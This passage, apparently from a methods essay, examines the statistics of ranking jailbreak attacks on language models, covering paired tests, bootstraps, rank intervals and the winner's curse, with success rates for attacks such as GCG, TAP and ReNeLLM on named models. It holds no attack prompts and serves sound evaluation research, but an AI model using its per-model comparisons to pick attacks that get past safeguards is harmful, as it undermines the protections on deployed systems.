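Some papers already report paired tests, mostly to compare two conditions rather than to rank many attacks. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails, tested two versions of the same 100 prompts. Between the versions, the ASR for one type of attack fell from 52% to 28% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a p-value of 3 in a million. On Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 42% to 17%, with a p-value about three times as high. Working backward from the exact test, 26 prompts must have changed from success to failure on Claude and 2 from failure to success, compared with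 29 and 4 on Gemini. The evidence for Gemini's slightly larger drop was weaker because more prompts changed in the opposite direction.

*EvoSafeHarness* (2026) used the McNemar test to evaluate a defense for AI agents and called an unpaired test inappropriate for attacks on the same tasks. Across 1,050 attack tasks, 385 attacks succeeded only without the defense and 11 succeeded only with it. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) combined McNemar tests with bootstrap intervals from 10,000 resamples of the prompts, and raised its p-values to account for the number of tests.

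### The behavior bootstrap

The McNemar test compares two attacks on one target. Fair-ASR ranks 11 attacks by their averages over five targets, and there is no comparably simple formula for the uncertainty of a place in that order. The bootstrap handles this case:

1. Arrange the verdicts in a table with one row for each behavior and one column for each combination of attack and target.
2. Draw 200 rows at random with replacement, copying every selected row in full.
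3. Recompute each attack's average ASR, its lead over each rival and the ranking.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times.
5. Take the middle 95% of the leads as an interval for the true lead, and count how often each pair of attacks changes order.

Drawing whole rows keeps the attacks' results on each behavior paired. For Best-of-N and TAP on Llama 3.1 8B, drawing behaviors separately for each attack would give a standard error of about 2.4 points on Best-of-N's lead, regardless of how much their failures overlap. Drawing whole rows would give about 1.5 points if TAP also failed on all eight behaviors that Best-of-N failed on, and about 2.5 if it failed on none of them. In the first case, TAP could not lead in any redraw, because it would never succeed where Best-of-N failed. In the second, it would lead in roughly 3% of redraws.

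Resampling whole rows also keeps each behavior's verdicts on different targets together. Each attack in Fair-ASR has 1,000 verdicts, but they are not independent, because a behavior that is hard to elicit from one model is likely to be hard to elicit from others. Resampling the verdicts individually would usually give intervals that are too narrow.

Miller regards the bootstrap as unnecessary for simple averages, where the formula gives almost the same answer with less work. That is true for one method's lead over another, but the bootstrap is more useful for ranks, medians and other quantities without a convenient formula. It can't produce outcomes missing from the original list. DeepInception had zero successes on gpt-oss-120b, so every redraw also has zero, and the bootstrap interval has no width, like the interval from the formula.

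He and colleagues ran a behavior bootstrap for Fair-ASR on two of their five targets, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b. They resampled the 200 requests 2,000 times, using the same resample for every attack, and recomputed how each attack's ASR grows with the number of responses it may draw from the target. Attacks still differed in how quickly they accumulated successes, and ASR still depended strongly on the number of responses allowed. Some intervals overlapped, and the researchers warn against treating small differences as definitive evidence about rank.

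That warning is sensible, but the analysis could have been more informative. Its redraws preserved the pairing, but the published intervals are for each attack separately, and such intervals can overlap even when a paired comparison shows a clear difference. By the ordinary formula, the interval is about 93.3% to 98.7% for Best-of-N on Llama 3.1 8B and 87.6% to 95.4% for TAP. These overlap, although the p-value for the difference could be as low as 0.004. The same 2,000 redraws could have produced an interval for the lead itself without more model calls.

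He and colleagues also note that their intervals come from redrawing existing responses and verdicts, so they don't reflect variation from rerunning the randomized attacks, sampling the target's answers again or using a different judge. This omitted variation may be substantial. The paper's two HarmBench tables use different attacker models, which should not affect Best-of-N because it uses none. Yet its ASR on gpt-oss-20b falls from 92.0% in one table to 85.5% in the other. If the second figure comes from a rerun, the rerun changed the ASR by 6.5 points, more than the 3.8-point margin for sampling behaviors at 92%.

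### Whether 200 behaviors are enough

Beyer and colleagues argue that common lists, which typically contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, are too small for reliable comparisons. Researchers often use only part of a list, and the paper cites evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts.

The main example in Beyer and colleagues' paper is a 2024 claim by Guan and colleagues that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 improve on earlier models by refusing more harmful requests and wrongly refusing fewer harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues estimated the underlying counts from a published chart and compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 313 harmful prompts, o1 gave the right response to 274 and Claude to 247, a significant difference ($p = 0.004$). On 250 harmless prompts, the counts were 232 and 222 ($p = 0.12$). They concluded that these public datasets alone could not establish both improvements,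 although they consider the original paper's findings sound because it also used larger internal datasets.

Both tests were unpaired, even though the two models had answered the same prompts. A paired test could lead to a different conclusion on the harmless prompts, where o1 made 18 mistakes and Claude made 28. If all of o1's mistakes were also Claude's, the exact McNemar test would give $p = 0.002$, and if none were, about 0.18. The difference would be significant if the models shared at least 13 mistakes. On the harmful prompts, the difference remains significant under every possible overlap. However, when Beyer and colleagues repeated the test with human labels instead of the original judge's, the scores were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant.

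The paper also gives reasons to use small datasets. Attacks take a lot of compute, and GCG with its default settings needs 256,000 forward passes through the target for a single prompt. Small lists let researchers with little computing power test ideas quickly, and a few dozen prompts can show a large effect. Careful selection can also make a small set more informative. In earlier work by Polo and colleagues, 100 well-chosen questions closely predicted models' scores on more than 15,000 questions from MMLU.

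Small lists can indeed detect large effects. If one attack succeeds on ten behaviors where another fails, and the reverse never happens, its lead on a list of 50 is 20 points, with a p-value of 0.002. This is a good reason to accept small lists for showing that a new attack works, but a weaker one for using them to rank established attacks, which may be only a few points apart. The MMLU result is about predicting overall scores, and a subset can do that well without separating scores that are close together. Beyer and colleagues also point out that small lists can create work for other researchers, who may have to rerun all the earlier methods on the same subset to make a fair comparison.

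To check whether GuidedBench has enough questions, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 bootstrap samples at each size from 10 to 200 questions and measured the width of the 95% interval for each attack's score. At 200 questions, the average width was 6.21 points, or about 3.1 on either side. They describe this as enough to distinguish attacks because their scores typically differ by more than 10 points, and they put the power of pairwise comparisons (the chance of detecting a real difference) above 90%.

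The width of 6.21 points looks small, since the formula for 200 verdicts at an ASR of 50% gives 13.9 points. Much of the difference comes from GuidedBench's low scores. Its ten attacks average between 0.35% and 29.45% on the main set of questions, and binary verdicts at those rates would give a mean width of about 8.3 points. Most of the rest probably comes from partial credit. GuidedBench checks each response against an average of 4.3 scoring points and awards the share that the response satisfies. These fractional scores vary less than binary verdicts with the same average, which is why Miller warns that the formula for binary verdicts gives intervals that are too wide for them. The 6.21-point width therefore doesn't carry over to a benchmark like Fair-ASR, which uses binary verdicts.

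The power claim is plausible for a gap of 10 points, which is more than four standard errors at the average width even without pairing. The problem is the assumption about typical gaps, because among the six of ten attacks that ran on all five models, only four of the 15 pairs have published averages more than 10 points apart. PAIR leads an attack called DRA by 1.4 points. Two hundred questions can separate the strongest of these attacks from the weakest, but that doesn't establish the order of attacks ranked next to each other.

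Huang and colleagues also justify the number 200 by diminishing returns, but every average has diminishing returns because its standard error falls with the square root of the sample size. Going from 100 questions to 200 narrows the confidence interval by about 29%, and so does going from 200 to 400. Diminishing returns therefore can't determine the right sample size, which depends on how small a difference in scores the benchmark needs to detect.

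### When requests resemble each other

All of these calculations assume that behaviors are independent draws, so they fail if a list contains many versions of the same request. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with a mathematics benchmark that generates its problems from templates. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from draw to draw when 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Intervals that assumed independence stayed about as narrow as before, so their coverage fell to 51% instead of the intended 95%.

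A standard approximation from survey statistics describes the loss. If a list consists of groups of $m$ related requests, and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within a group, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For the templates in Qiu's study, $\rho$ was about 0.74. AdvBench has 520 requests but only 58 distinct ones, so there are about nine versions of each. If those versions were as strongly correlated as Qiu's mathematics problems, the whole list would be about as precise as 75 independent requests. The correlation in AdvBench may well be lower, but the list is clearly less precise than 520 independent requests would be. Beyer and colleagues describe a similar problem in HarmfulQA, a list of 1,920 prompts in which 20 prompts can share one sentence frame.

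The reliability of a comparison between two attacks depends on how correlated their differences are across related requests. If both attacks fail on all ten variants of a template, the variants don't distort the comparison, because none of them is discordant. But if one attack happens to work on the template and the other doesn't, all ten variants are discordant in the same direction. The McNemar test would treat them as ten independent coin tosses and give $p = 0.002$, although they might contain little more evidence than one toss.

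The usual remedy is to redraw whole groups of related requests in the bootstrap, or to use the equivalent formula, which Miller calls a clustered standard error. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one. Redrawing groups works poorly when there are few of them. In Qiu's experiment with ten templates, it raised coverage from 51% to only 85%. On a programming benchmark, where all 40 tasks in a sample came from one software project, the intervals never contained the right score because there was only one group to redraw.

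## Why ranks are harder to estimate than scores

When the data change slightly, a score changes slightly. A rank doesn't change at all until two scores cross, and then it jumps by a whole place. An attack's rank is one plus the number of attacks with a higher score,

$$r_a = 1 + \#\{k : S_k > S_a\},$$

so only the signs of the differences count. In the HarmBench extract, averaged over the 19 complete targets, only 3.1 points separate GCG in first place from TAP in fourth, and PAIR is another 5.5 points behind. If GCG lost 3.2 points and the others stayed where they were, it would fall from first place to fourth. PAIR could gain five points and still be last. An error of a few points can therefore cost several places in a crowded part of the table and none elsewhere.

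Errors can also move the leader only down the ranking. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 27 teams tried to detect false statements that AI models had made about images. Vázquez, Li and colleagues redrew the test items 25,000 times with the ordinary bootstrap. On one of the contest's measures, the team at the top of the English table had an average rank of 2.9, with a 95% interval from 1 to 10. Even this interval may be too narrow, because the ordinary bootstrap tends to understate uncertainty among close competitors.

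### The ordinary bootstrap near ties

Suppose two attacks are equally good, but one happens to lead by one standard error on the list of behaviors tested. The bootstrap resamples that list, so the differences it produces center on the observed lead instead of zero. That attack therefore leads in about 84% of the resamples, even though it would lead on only 50% of new lists.

A longer list of behaviors would not help. Four times as many behaviors would halve the standard error, but would also halve the typical lead that arises by chance, and the share of redraws in which the leading attack stays ahead depends only on the ratio of the two. If two attacks are equally good, one of them will still lead in more than 90% of redraws in about one study out of five.

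Ranks become harder to estimate as the number of competitors grows. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scores of ten equally good models will span about three standard errors by chance. The bootstrap keeps that spread and adds fresh noise to it, so the model at the bottom rarely reaches the top in a redraw, even though it is as good as the leader. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) shows that bootstrap intervals for ranks can miss the true rank too often when there are more than two competitors.

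Near-ties can also make ranks hard to estimate. According to *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009), the critical gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the sample grows, at the same rate as the standard error. Gaps much smaller than this behave like exact ties, and much larger gaps don't cause the problem.

In simulations, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, found that bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against using bootstrap intervals for ranks at all, because institutions tend to differ by small amounts. Attacks often do too, as the top four in the HarmBench extract show.

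The bootstrap's failure affects ranks and the share of redraws in which one attack leads. Its interval for the size of a lead is still sound, because the difference between two averages changes smoothly as the averages change. The most reliable rank intervals, described below, are based on these intervals for differences.

### Redrawing fewer behaviors

One remedy is the m-out-of-N bootstrap, which draws only $m$ of the $N$ available items each time. Smaller redraws are noisier, so accidental gaps between equally good methods matter less relative to the noise. In a ranking of schools, *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* found that redraws of 35.5% of the usual size gave intervals 58% longer on average than ordinary redraws did.

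Xu and colleagues apply this idea to language model leaderboards, with $m = N^{0.9}$ rounded down. For a list of 200 behaviors, that gives 117. Applied to a table of attacks, their procedure would run as follows:

1. Draw 117 behaviors with replacement, and keep every attack's verdicts on each of them.
2. Score and rank all the attacks on this draw. If some of them tie, divide the tied places equally among them.
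3. Repeat 5,000 times, and record how often each attack takes each place. The resulting table is the rank probability matrix.
4. For each attack, cut off the best 10% and the worst 10% of its places. What remains is its 80% rank interval.
5. Go down the original order and put attacks in the same tier for as long as all their intervals have at least one rank in common. When they no longer do, start a new tier.

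The five redraws of the library example are enough to show how to fill in the matrix. Repeat came first in three and second in two, which gives the first row.

| Attack | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 80% rank interval | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 1–2 | 1 |
| Quiz | 40% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 1–4 | 1 |
| Flatter | 0% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2–4 | 1 |
| Translate | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 3–4 | 2 |

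A boundary between tiers doesn't mean that the attacks on either side are clearly different. Repeat, Quiz and Flatter share a tier because any of them could be second. Translate starts a new tier because it could not, but its interval overlaps with Flatter's, and the two changed places in one redraw out of five.

I have a more serious doubt about whether the redraws are small enough. Xu and colleagues prove that their method recovers the right rank probabilities as $N$ grows, provided that $m/N$ shrinks to zero. With $m = N^{0.9}$, that ratio shrinks so slowly that it reaches a tenth only at ten billion tasks. When each redraw uses 117 of 200 behaviors, its noise is just 31% larger than in an ordinary bootstrap. If two attacks are equally good but one has an observed lead of one standard error, the share of redraws in which the leader ranks first would fall from 84% to 78%. The chance that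 one of two equally good attacks ranks first in more than 90% of redraws would fall from 20% to about 9%. This is a real improvement, but the intervals will still be too narrow among close competitors.

If the exponent is too small, the redraws become so small that they blur real differences. In one of the paper's simulations, two models had true success rates of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks. The better model ranked first in 96.9% of redraws with an exponent of 0.9, but only 80.8% with an exponent of 0.6. Xu and colleagues chose 0.9 before looking at the benchmark results, and their simulations support it as a compromise for correcting scores. They did not check how often the rank intervals contain the true rank, and they describe the intervals as summaries of the redraws that are not guaranteed to all hold at once.

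### What the leaderboards show

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix 500 real software issues. A snapshot from February 2026 had 173 entries, each a language model combined with the software that lets it act as an agent. Two entries tied for first place with 79.2%. They took first place in 30.5% and 29.0% of the redraws, and the third entry, with 78.8%, took it in 26.4%. Both leaders had rank intervals from 1 to 6, and 13 entries shared the top tier.

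The number of models tied for first depends on the level chosen for the intervals. The top tier has 13 models with 80% intervals, which is a fairly low level, but 24 with 95% intervals and 29 with 99% intervals.

Xu and colleagues analyzed 14 benchmarks, and several models shared the top tier in 12 of them. The top tier was most crowded on benchmarks with few tasks. It included five of seven models on a customer-service benchmark with 50 tasks, and 19 of 81 on an instruction-following benchmark of the same length.

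None of these are red teaming data, but the same calculation would work on such data, since it needs only a score between 0 and 1 for every method on every item. For Fair-ASR, that score could be the share of the five targets on which an attack succeeded with a given behavior. But ReNeLLM leads on every target, so Fair-ASR's top tier may well contain only that attack, with the crowding further down the ranking.

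One assumption that also has to carry over is that the items are independent draws, which is doubtful for lists with many similar requests. SWE-bench Verified has a similar weakness, because its 500 tasks come from only 12 software projects. When Xu and colleagues made all tasks from a project vary together, the top tier shrank from 13 entries to four. The smaller tier is no reason to trust the ranking more, because Qiu's experiments with mathematics problems showed that resampling a handful of groups can give intervals that are much too narrow. Xu and colleagues treat the result as a stress test, and this version of their analysis also didn't use the smaller redraws.

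The other assumption is that the pool of methods is fixed. A new attack can lower the ranks of others without changing their scores, so a rank interval holds only for the attacks that were in the table when it was computed. The theory also doesn't account for how attacks got into the pool, which matters a great deal if their inventors had already seen the test list.

### The winner's curse

The method ranked first is usually good, but it has usually been lucky as well, so its score tends to be higher than its true success rate. This effect is known as the winner's curse. It occurs even when each method's score is unbiased, because choosing the highest score favors methods whose scores were raised by random error.

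Selection inflates the winner's score more when many attacks are closely matched. If ten attacks would each succeed on exactly half of all possible behaviors, and their verdicts are independent, the best of the ten will score about 55.4% on average on a list of 200 behaviors. With only two such attacks, the winner would average 52.0%. An attack that is far better than the others gains almost nothing from selection, since it would have won without any luck.

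Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation from the same redraws that give the rank probabilities. Let $w_r(k)$ be the method in place $k$ in redraw $r$, let $S^{(r)}$ be a score in that redraw, and let $S$ be a score on the full list. With $B$ redraws, the amount to subtract from the score in place $k$ is

$$\hat b(k) = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{r=1}^{B}\Big(S^{(r)}_{w_r(k)} - S_{w_r(k)}\Big).$$

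In each redraw, the full-list scores stand in for the true scores. If the winner of a redraw scores 93% there and 91% on the full list, luck raised its score by two points. This excess overstates the effect of luck on the full list, because the redraws are smaller. A score based on $m$ behaviors is noisier than one based on $N$ by a factor of $\sqrt{N/m}$, and the excess due to luck is larger by the same factor. The correction is therefore the average excess multiplied by $\sqrt{m/N}$. With 117 of 200 behaviors, this multiplier is 0.76, so an average excess of two points gives a correction of about 1.5 points.

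On SWE-bench Verified, the correction lowered the two leaders' scores by 0.9 points, from 79.2% to 78.3%. It was more than one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks and reached 3.86 points on the 50-task instruction benchmark. The correction depends on a method's place in the table rather than on which method holds it, so it doesn't change the order.

Xu and colleagues provide two good pieces of evidence that the correction works. First, they split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. On average across the benchmarks, the winner's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points before the correction and by 0.73 after it. Second, they simulated benchmarks that resembled SWE-bench Verified, with known true scores. The correction cut the winner's average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21, while the ordinary bootstrap left 0.46.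 The typical size of the error in the winner's score fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because removing the bias doesn't remove the sampling noise.

The correction can also subtract too much. In the simulation with true rates of 50% and 60%, the winner's score was inflated by less than 0.01 points, but the correction subtracted about 0.18.

An inflation of 0.9 points is larger than seven of the 13 rises in the top score on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, which had a median of 0.8 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that a claim to a new record needs a larger margin than the estimated inflation. I find the comparison suggestive, but it isn't a test, because the previous record was inflated too. A rise of 0.8 points would also fail a paired test, because it is four tasks out of 500 and the McNemar test requires at least six.

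Adding tasks reduces the inflation slowly, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. By the paper's estimate, SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce it to half a point and about 10,000 for a quarter of a point.

### Rank intervals from differences

Mogstad and colleagues avoid redrawing ranks. They put intervals around the differences between scores, where the bootstrap is sound, and then count. If two competitors are certainly better than a given one and three are certainly worse, then its rank among ten must be between 3 and 7. In general, with $p$ competitors, the interval is

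$$\big[\,1 + \text{number clearly better},\;\; p - \text{number clearly worse}\,\big].$$

The intervals for the differences all have to hold at the same time, so they must be wider than ordinary ones. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) describe how *csranks*, a software package for this purpose, finds the right width. It simulates the errors in all the differences together, divides each error by its standard error, and takes the largest result in each simulation. It then sets the width using the value that this largest result exceeds only 5% of the time. The method also handles ties. If two attacks are equally good, the interval for their difference should contain zero, and the rank interval then leaves their order open.

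Paired tests can replace the intervals. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini test, for each pair of models, whether A is better than B and whether B is better than A, and they adjust for the number of comparisons. They also describe an indifference margin. With a margin of two points, one model counts as better only if the data show that it leads by more than two points, so a tiny but certain lead doesn't earn a higher rank.

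Fair-ASR's published totals allow a partial calculation of this kind. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP ranks fourth of the seven attacks in the extract, with 17 failures in 200. Here are exact McNemar tests of TAP against the other six, at both extremes of how the unpublished failures could overlap:

| Rival | Rival's failures | p if no failures coincide | p if as many as possible coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
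| ReNeLLM | 2 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |
| Best-of-N | 8 | 0.11 | 0.004 |
| CodeAttack | 9 | 0.17 | 0.008 |
| CipherChat | 31 | 0.06 | 0.0001 |
| PAIR | 41 | 0.002 | under 0.0001 |
| AutoDAN | 141 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |

After a standard correction for making six comparisons, all the differences in the last column remain significant, and TAP's rank is exactly 4. In the other column, only ReNeLLM is clearly better than TAP and only PAIR and AutoDAN are clearly worse, so TAP's rank could be anything from 2 to 5.

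Mogstad and colleagues distinguish three questions that such intervals can answer: where one particular competitor ranks, what the whole order is, and which competitors could be among the best few. A developer with time to run three attacks needs to answer the third, and the answer is a list of every attack that the data can't exclude from the top three. Such a list can be short. In the PISA tests of school students, only a small set of developed countries could have been among the top three. But when a program in the Seattle area helped poor families move to districts ranked in the top third for upward mobility, the data were too noisy to show that a given district belonged there.

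In the simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, intervals from pairwise tests contained the true ranks 98% of the time with ties and 99.9% without. They were wider than necessary, but that is a much smaller fault than the bootstrap's 66% coverage.

### A new target, or one more rerun

All the intervals so far treat the targets as fixed. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* uses a two-level method that extends to new targets. Applied to red teaming, it would first compute each attack's rank interval on every target separately. For each attack, it would then sort the lower ends of these intervals and take a low value, and sort the upper ends and take a high value. These two values give a range for the attack's rank on a new target, if that target comes from the same population as the old ones.

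The guarantee requires many targets. The range automatically includes every rank unless the permitted error at the level of targets is at least $2/(m+1)$, where $m$ is now the number of targets. For Fair-ASR's five targets, that minimum is one third. After adding the usual 5% for errors within a target, the range could be guaranteed correct only about 62% of the time. With HarmBench's 19 complete targets, this would rise to 85%.

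Checking a leaderboard repeatedly also makes a false winner more likely. If someone reruns two equally good attacks 20 times and applies an ordinary 5% test to the accumulated results after every rerun, the test has about a 25% chance of declaring a winner at some point. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that allows a check after every rerun. For the claim that A beats B, the method keeps a running total of evidence that starts at 1. If the claim is false, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks. The method sets its threshold above 20 to account for comparing many pairs, and it reports a pair as unresolved until the total for one direction reaches that threshold.

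Gao and colleagues compared ten models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In nine of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the ranking over all 20, always among the same three closely matched models. Their method settled the order of 41 of the 45 pairs of models after two runs.

This certainty applies only to the fixed list. The method accounts for randomness in the models' answers and the judge's scores, but Gao and colleagues state that it doesn't extend to unseen items. For red teaming, it would support the claim that one attack has a higher expected ASR on these 200 behaviors. It also assumes that the runs are independent, and they wouldn't be if they shared a cache of old responses.

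### Tuning and testing on the same list

The winner's curse gets worse when a researcher develops a new attack on the same behaviors later used to test it. The published table then includes only the version that did best in an earlier, unreported comparison.

Suppose a researcher tries 20 variants of an attack on 200 behaviors and reports the best one. All 20 variants have a true ASR of 50%, as does the older attack they are meant to beat, which is run only once. If the correlation between any two attacks' verdicts is 0.5, the best variant will score about 54.7% on average, while the older attack will average 50%. By a normal approximation, the new attack will appear significantly better at the 5% level in about 21% of such studies, compared with 2.5% if the researcher tried only one variant.

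Resampling the published table cannot reveal whether a method's score is inflated because only its luckiest variant was reported. A bootstrap of the behaviors draws from the same results, including that variant's lucky successes, and the correction by Xu and colleagues can only account for competitors it has data on. They list adaptive submissions and selective reporting among the biases their method does not address.

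Tuning adds to the bias that comes from luck. A researcher who reads through the failures and rewrites a template until they turn into successes has fitted the attack to those particular requests. Only some of that work will help on other behaviors, and the score on the original list can't be used to tell how much.

Choosing the attack variant on some behaviors and testing it on others removes the selection bias. Splitting one list in half allows this, but the shorter test list makes the final score less precise. A second benchmark avoids this loss of precision if its behaviors are new. JailbreakBench would only partly meet that condition for an attack tuned on HarmBench, because the two lists overlap.

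## Resampling the targets

An attack can do well on behaviors its inventors never saw and still owe its rank to the models it faced. To estimate how much a lead depends on those models, treat each target as a single observation. Take attack A's lead over attack B on each of the $m$ targets, averaged over behaviors, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of these leads. The standard error of the average lead over targets is

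$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{targets}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

The target bootstrap, which redraws the $m$ targets with replacement, does the same job and also works for ranks.

### HarmBench without Llama 2

GCG ranks first across the 19 HarmBench targets with complete results, with an average lead of 2.0 points over AutoDAN. On individual targets, the gap ranges from 34.7 points in GCG's favor to 25.0 in AutoDAN's. The standard deviation of these gaps is 16.4 points, so the standard error of the average lead is about 3.8 points, nearly twice the lead. If the targets were resampled, AutoDAN would rank ahead of GCG roughly 30% of the time.

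Here is GCG's average lead for each family of models, calculated from the table that Mazeika and colleagues published:

| Family | Targets | GCG's lead over AutoDAN (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 3 | 32.0 |
| Qwen | 2 | 11.2 |
| Baichuan 2 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Vicuna | 2 | 0.5 |
| Koala | 2 | 0.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | −1.7 |
| Zephyr | 1 | −5.5 |
| OpenChat | 1 | −7.2 |
| Starling | 1 | −8.0 |
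| R2D2 | 1 | −11.5 |
| SOLAR | 1 | −15.0 |
| Orca 2 | 2 | −22.1 |

GCG ranks first only when the three Llama 2 models are included. Without them, AutoDAN averages 61.9%, TAP-Transfer 61.6%, TAP 58.5% and GCG 58.3%, which puts GCG fourth. GCG stays first when any other model family in the table is left out, although its lead over TAP-Transfer shrinks to 0.2 points without Vicuna. AutoDAN succeeded less than 3% of the time on each Llama 2 model, probably because its search starts from hand-written jailbreaks and Meta had put Llama 2 Chat through several rounds of manual red teaming.

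Some leads are much steadier, such as TAP's lead over PAIR, which averages 5.6 points with a standard error over targets of 1.2. The two attacks work in similar ways, and a model that resists one tends to resist the other. The choice of targets matters most when the attacks have little in common, which is also when readers are most likely to want a comparison.

Newer models show the same dependence. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, used AI agents to reimplement 30 attacks from the papers describing them, then ran them all on ten targets using AdvBench requests and a single judge. On GPT-4, attacks that revise their prompts after seeing the target's answers had an average ASR of 71.5%, against 45.0% for attacks that generate many candidates and keep the best. On GPT-5.1 the order was reversed, with 26.8% for the attacks that revise and 50.9% for those that pick the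 best candidate. One attack, JAIL-CON-CIT, succeeded on every request against Qwen3-14B, on 94% against GPT-5.1 and on none against gpt-oss-120b. Fang and colleagues conclude that results from any single model may not generalize. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) also found that the strongest attack was not the same for all three Anthropic models it tested.

### Five targets

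Fair-ASR has only five targets, so the problem is worse. Best-of-N leads TAP by 11.0 points on average. The differences on the five targets (Best-of-N minus TAP) are 4.5, −1.5, 34.0, 48.5 and −30.5 points, which gives a standard error of 13.9. With five observations, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the mean instead of 1.96, so it runs from about −28 to 50 points.

The choice of behaviors matters far less here than the choice of targets. The standard error from sampling behaviors is at most about 4.1 points, less than a third of the standard error over targets. Its exact value depends on how the two attacks' successes overlap, which can't be worked out from the published totals. The 4.1-point limit assumes the worst case, in which the successes overlap as little as possible on every target and the leads on all five targets rise and fall together from one list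 of behaviors to the next.

A bootstrap of five targets leaves out any given target in $0.8^5$, or 33%, of draws. The share is similar with 19 targets (36%), but with five, each target makes up a fifth of the average, so leaving one out has a large effect. TAP leads Best-of-N in 597 of the 3,125 possible draws, or 19%. That percentage is probably too low, because the bootstrap understates the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{(m-1)/m}$, where $m$ is the number of targets. This reduces the standard error from 13.9 points to 12.4 with five targets, but makes little difference with 19.

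Five targets are few enough to check by hand what each family contributes. The table gives average ASRs in percent when one family is left out:

| Family left out | ReNeLLM | CodeAttack | CipherChat | Best-of-N | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 | 81.3 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (two models) | 98.3 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 72.5 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss (two models) | 99.0 | 93.5 | 91.3 | 81.2 | 90.3 |
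| GPT-4o (one model) | 98.8 | 91.1 | 86.6 | 88.0 | 66.6 |

Every omission of target models changes the order of the attacks below ReNeLLM. CipherChat moves above CodeAttack without the Llama models, and Best-of-N moves above CipherChat without GPT-4o. Without the gpt-oss models, TAP leads Best-of-N by 9.2 points, and Best-of-N drops from fourth to seventh among the 11 attacks.

ReNeLLM led on all five targets in the main table, so it stays first however those targets are resampled, but this result covers only mixtures of those five models. He and colleagues provide a partial check on other models in a smaller experiment on JailbreakBench, with at most 20 responses per behavior and GPT-4o as the judge. Of the four published attacks tested, ReNeLLM again did best on both gpt-oss models and on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On GPT-5, however, it succeeded on 31% of behaviors and TAP on 50%. On Claude Sonnet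 4.6 the figures were 21% and 43%. Both gaps are significant under the McNemar test, regardless of how the two attacks' successes overlap. The judge, the behaviors and the response limit were the same for every target, so they can't explain why ReNeLLM won on three targets and lost on two.

### Redrawing behaviors and targets together

The spread between targets does not capture error from the choice of behaviors. If the list of behaviors happens to suit attack A, it raises A's lead on every target alike, so the results are consistent across targets but all biased in the same direction. The bootstrap therefore has to resample behaviors as well as targets to support a claim about new targets.

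Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied a method for tables in which two sets of units cross, such as customers and films. For Fair-ASR it would run as follows:

1. Draw 200 behaviors with replacement.
2. Separately, draw five targets with replacement.
3. Wherever a drawn behavior meets a drawn target, copy the verdicts of all the attacks.
4. Recompute the averages and the ranking, and repeat a few thousand times.

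When behaviors and targets are both resampled, the number of times each was drawn is multiplied to give the number of times their shared verdict appears. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains, using an example of people responding to words, that a result appears six times if one of its units is drawn twice and the other three times. If a target is not drawn, all 200 of its verdicts per attack are left out.

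Resampling individual verdicts approximates the effect of new behaviors poorly and the effect of new targets far worse, because it divides the variance between targets by 1,000 instead of five. For Best-of-N's lead over TAP, this method gives a standard error of at most 2.1 points, while the spread between targets gives 13.9. According to a formula Owen derives, the same method would understate the variance due to films in Netflix's ratings by a factor of more than 50,000.

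Redrawing both sides is not exact either. The statistician Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exact for crossed data of this kind. Owen showed that the two-way version errs mildly on the side of caution in large tables, because it counts the leftover variation in single cells about three times. In the notation introduced earlier, where $\sigma_T^2$, $\sigma_B^2$ and $\sigma_R^2$ are the variances of the lead due to targets, behaviors and the remainder, its expected variance for a complete table works out as

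$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{m}\Big)\frac{\sigma_T^2}{m}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}+c\,\frac{\sigma_R^2}{nm}.$$

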